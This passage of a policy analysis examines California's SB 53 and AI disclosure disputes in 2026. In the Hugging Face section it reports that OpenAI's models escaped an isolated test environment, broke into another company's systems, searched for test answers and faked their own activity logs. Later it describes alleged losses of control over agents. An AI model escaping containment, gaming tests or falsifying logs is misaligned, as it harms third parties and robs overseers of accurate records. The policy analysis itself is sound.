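Lehane (2025), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote to Governor Newsom on 11 August asking California to treat a developer as compliant with state rules if it either signed a parallel set of rules, such as the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, or made a safety agreement with a relevant US federal agency. His letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, did not mention SB 53 or make the trade groups' argument about trade secrets.

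Lehane objected mainly to duplication. He argued that inconsistent state rules would burden American companies while Chinese competitors ignored them, and he wanted California to exempt smaller developers from requirements that large ones could meet more easily. His letter came closest to the secrecy debate when he said that national bodies could run tests that states could not, including tests that required access to sensitive information.

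His proposal could still have reduced what the public learned. He did not say that a federal agreement would have to include public disclosure, so a company might have satisfied California by letting a federal agency test its models in private. The final law gave OpenAI a small part of what it wanted by letting Cal OES accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of California's if they are at least as strict. Signing the European code does not exempt a developer from SB 53.

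Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reported that Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, suspected the company just wanted fewer bills. He did not believe that its main concern was consistency, and pointed out that it had never set out coherent principles for federal regulation.

### The Hugging Face incident and OpenAI's 2026 request

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing internally had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. KQED reported that OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability and that they had apparently searched for the answers to the test. Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the intrusion.

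According to the state, OpenAI did not have to report the incident under SB 53. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told legislators on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. KQED explained that the law covers only incidents that injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that it excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

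But the exclusion covers only models that deceive their developer during a test designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI was testing hacking ability. After Snow spoke, an independent investigation found that OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which might count as deceiving the developer. But SB 53 requires developers to report deception only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and it is debatable whether the faked logs did.

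The July 2025 version of the bill might well have covered the incident. It required developers to report a loss of control that damaged property, including intangible property, and a break-in at another company arguably qualified. Removing this requirement did little to protect trade secrets from competitors, because the report would have been confidential, but it made the state less likely to hear about an event like this one.

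Wiener told Mission Local he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said passing SB 1047 would have let California start work on mandatory audits earlier. The audits that legislators cut from SB 53 would not have helped, because they were not due to begin until 2030. Cal OES replied that SB 53 was never meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

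On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law. In a LinkedIn post quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents. It defined these as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development, to stop models from getting around a developer's internal controls.

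According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI was the first major AI company to call for changes to SB 53. Accounts differ on how much of a reversal this was. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company had lobbied against SB 53 the year before, while The Next Web said OpenAI had not supported the bill until Newsom signed it. OpenAI had clearly opposed SB 1047.

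OpenAI still wanted a national standard, but it now described compatible state laws as a route to one. It continued to reject a "patchwork of state laws" in *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. The August proposal was about monitoring and security, so a company could comply without publishing anything new. The proposal therefore did not conflict with the trade groups' arguments about secrecy, although monitoring would create more sensitive records for companies to protect.

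Some observers suspected a commercial motive. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new requirements could protect OpenAI by raising costs for smaller rivals, though he added that the safeguards might also be necessary. Small companies would avoid those costs if the rules, like most of SB 53's requirements, applied only to large developers.

Calvin found it "a little funny" that OpenAI now spoke of supporting SB 53, but he welcomed the request because policymakers were not yet used to the idea that a model could be dangerous before its release. In September OpenAI also endorsed California bills on independent risk assessments and standards for AI auditors (Nair, 2026), and it asked Congress for mandatory safety rules. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, the rules would include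 a requirement for written notice when a model circumvents security controls, which would have applied to the Hugging Face incident.

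## What the first year of disclosure has shown

Three days before SB 53 took effect, Elon Musk's company xAI sued California over a different disclosure law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish information about their training data. xAI said the law would destroy its trade secrets. A company could make some of the same arguments against SB 53.

### xAI's lawsuit over training data

AB 2013 covers generative AI systems available to the public in California, whatever the size of the developer. Developers must describe where their training data came from, when they collected it, and whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information (Tech Newsday, *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law*, 2026). They must post this description on their own websites (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026).

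Unlike SB 53, AB 2013 has no redaction clause and no exception for trade secrets. A developer's main protection is that the law requires only a "high-level summary", which can, for example, give the size of its datasets as a general range. But the summary must also give the sources or owners of the data, and these can include exclusive suppliers.

xAI argued that its datasets were "valuable precisely because they are not public", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). If so, forced publication would take its property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids. xAI also claimed that the law violated the First Amendment by compelling it to speak. The law firm Goodwin (2026) describes a third claim, that the law is unconstitutionally vague, partly because developers cannot tell how much detail it requires. That fits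 awkwardly with the first claim. If the required level of detail is unclear, it is hard to be sure that the law requires anyone to reveal a secret.

PPC Land (2026) reported that on 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued, because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. He accepted that details about datasets could be trade secrets, but xAI had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or that it cleaned its data in ways that competitors did not. A developer with a more specific claim might do better, and could ask to file its evidence under seal.

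On free speech, the judge applied intermediate scrutiny, according to AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta*. Under this test, a law must serve an important government interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. xAI appealed, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom" in a brief quoted in Moreno's *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026).

There is little sign so far that AB 2013 has caused much of the exposure at issue in the lawsuit. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, called the law "modest on its face" and noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had already published their summaries. xAI has complied too. According to a summary by the privacy group S.T.O.P. (2026), supporters of the law told the appeals court in a brief that xAI had done so "without apparent harm to its business". The supporters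 had an interest in saying so, and outsiders would struggle to detect such harm, but xAI was well placed to describe any.

The property claim would be weaker against SB 53, because developers may redact trade secrets. The free speech claim might be stronger, because a framework contains judgments about which dangers are serious and what would be enough to control them, whereas the source of a dataset is a fact. In 2024 the same appeals court blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation. But SB 53 defines catastrophic risk itself and mostly requires developers to describe their own practices.

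### What an outside reviewer saw at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In March 2026 METR published *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2026), on Anthropic's report about the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had given METR an unredacted copy of the report and other materials, and the review covered both the quality of the evidence and the redactions for the public version. Anthropic later sent METR a revised text, and METR expected the company to update the public version to match.

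In October METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, which is when a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct. But Anthropic had left some examples out of the public version, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

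This is evidence about the effect of secrecy, since the missing material changed an expert's view of a safety measure. It does not show that Anthropic was wrong to withhold the examples, because details of how a company monitors its models can be security-sensitive, and SB 53 would let a developer redact them for that reason.

SB 53 probably did not govern these omissions, however, because its redaction clause applies to the frameworks and transparency reports the law requires. Anthropic publishes its risk reports under its own Responsible Scaling Policy and has a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, for its legal duties. If it used part of a risk report to meet its duty to summarize risk assessments for a new model, the clause would cover that part. Otherwise, Anthropic could omit material without giving a reason, as long as the report was not materially misleading.

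The state may have received some of the same information in Anthropic's confidential internal-use summaries, but those don't have to include the examples that changed METR's mind.

METR's reviews are also evidence that outsiders can check information without making it public. METR read the withheld material and told the public how it affected the conclusion. The audits that legislators cut from SB 53 could have made something similar compulsory. Currently, a developer can choose its reviewer, decide what to show it, or do without one.

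### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the complaint concerned a promise OpenAI made in May in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the document it wrote to comply with the law. OpenAI had said it would assess each new model for the risks of hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and assign it a tier from one to three for each risk.

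OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of their system cards gave tiers. OpenAI had tested the models under an older policy, its Preparedness Framework, and rated Astra "critical", the highest level, for hacking. But according to the Midas Project, that policy has no assessment for loss of control, and OpenAI released Astra only weeks after disclosing that its models had broken into Hugging Face.

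OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident" it had complied. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and that the newer document explained how its practices matched specific legal requirements.

This reply does not settle the matter. SB 53 required OpenAI to publish a summary if it assessed Astra for loss of control, and if it made no such assessment, it seems to have broken its own commitment, which the law makes binding. OpenAI might argue that its other tests assessed the same risk under different names, but then it could easily have named those tests and the tier they implied.

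The episode has little to do with trade secrets. A tier is a single number, and OpenAI had already published a more revealing rating of Astra's hacking ability. Redacting the tiers would have required OpenAI to describe and justify the redaction. It instead left them out entirely, so someone had to compare the system cards with the framework to notice they were missing.

The Midas Project had made a similar accusation in February over an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said the potential violation was especially embarrassing because SB 53 only requires a company to adopt a safety plan of its choice, communicate honestly about it and not violate it. The Attorney General's office told Fortune (2026) that it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state" but did not comment on the merits.

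### The state's lawsuit against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). His office said it was also monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California law. In November he sued. The first page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53.

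Bonta alleges that OpenAI obstructed the investigation, answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. He says OpenAI admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI can contest these allegations in court.

If these claims are true, they are the year's clearest evidence of excessive secrecy. The state's main way to see what a company has redacted under SB 53 is through the Attorney General's investigative powers, but this would be slow if companies also redact their answers to subpoenas. SB 53's incident reports would probably not have given the state the missing information either, since developers need not report a loss of control that hurts nobody.

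### Unannounced changes to safety frameworks

A company can also make its commitments harder to track by changing them without clearly saying so. For *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks and whatever each developer had published about its revisions. He traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. He counted a change as material if it altered, for example, when a commitment applied, how binding it was or what would follow from a dangerous test result.

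For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the developer's account of the revision would learn what had changed and in which direction. If so, the change was announced. If the account mentioned the commitment, or the group it belonged to, but not what had happened to it, the change was partly announced. Eight revisions came with an account that he could check in this way:

| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Not announced |
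|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 |
| OpenAI, beta to version 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 |
| Meta, version 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 |
| Microsoft, version 1 to 2026 version | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 |
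| Naver, 2024 version to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 |
| Total | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 |

Developers did not announce 30 percent of the changes at all and did not fully announce 64 percent. xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of them.

Across the twelve revisions, 75 percent of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them out of the framework. Where developers gave an account of their changes, they did not fully announce 70 percent of these, compared with 52 percent of the changes that strengthened a commitment. Google DeepMind, for instance, had used the example of a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress to help define one danger threshold. It replaced this example with a vaguer comparison to "historical rates" and announced that it had "sharpened" its thresholds.

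These numbers are approximate. AI models did much of the coding, and nobody other than Zhu independently checked it by hand. The models often disagreed with him about whether a change was announced or only partly announced. But when two other models coded a sample of 50 items, they put the share of changes not fully announced at 52 and 55 percent, compared with his 58 percent. The study does not compare AI with other industries, and Zhu does not infer that companies meant to hide anything.

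SB 53 requires developers to justify material changes but not to list them. In Zhu's sample, the share of changes not fully announced was 60 percent for the three revisions before the law took effect and 67 percent for the five after it. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law made disclosure worse, but they give no sign of improvement.

He proposes that developers list every material change and its direction. A redline, which marks every edit to the text, would be enough. Anthropic already publishes redlines for most of its revisions, but not for the large one in the table.

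The case for this rule is strong because it would reveal almost nothing secret. If both versions of a framework are public, competitors and attackers can already compare them, and a list of changes only saves other readers the work. This does not apply when a company takes down the old text. Anthropic has published a list of changes to its Frontier Compliance Framework but withdrawn the three earlier versions, so readers cannot check whether the list is complete.

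### The OpenAI dismissals

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation had found "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It said the firings were not about safety concerns or speaking out, but did not explain what the three had done.

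Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him for how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he received no further details. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said that Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and that he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

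SB 53's whistleblower rules would not protect a disclosure to METR as such. They cover disclosures to certain officials and colleagues, but not to an outside evaluator, even one the developer has hired. The federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets to officials would not apply either, because METR is not a government body.

An employee whose employer has told them to talk to an evaluator shouldn't normally need whistleblower protection, but the employer and employee may later disagree about what the employee was allowed to share. If the researchers were covered employees and had first raised a catastrophic danger with their managers, SB 53 might protect them from retaliation for that report. But the company could still punish them for a separate breach of its confidentiality policy if it could prove that it would have done so even without the report.

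The public accounts are too limited to show whether sensitive information was exposed or the company was too secretive. If OpenAI is right, its employees mishandled sensitive information, but SB 53 had not required anyone to publish it. If the researchers are right, the company used confidentiality rules against people whose work was to help outsiders check its safety. The researchers also feared that the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety, which could make employees less willing to report an unjustified redaction.

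### Evidence of actual leaks

None of these episodes involved a competitor copying a trade secret from an SB 53 document, an attacker using one, or a leak from Cal OES. This is only modestly reassuring, because a competitor that learned something useful from a framework would have no reason to admit it, and the original developer might never find out. A theft from Cal OES could also go unreported. California's data breach notification rules protect personal information, so they might not require the agency to announce the theft of a company's risk summaries.

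Developers and trade groups that want weaker disclosure rules would have good reason to publicise a real loss from disclosure if they discovered one. In its case against AB 2013, xAI had a strong incentive to identify a specific secret at risk, and the court was willing to consider it, but the judge found xAI's claims too general.
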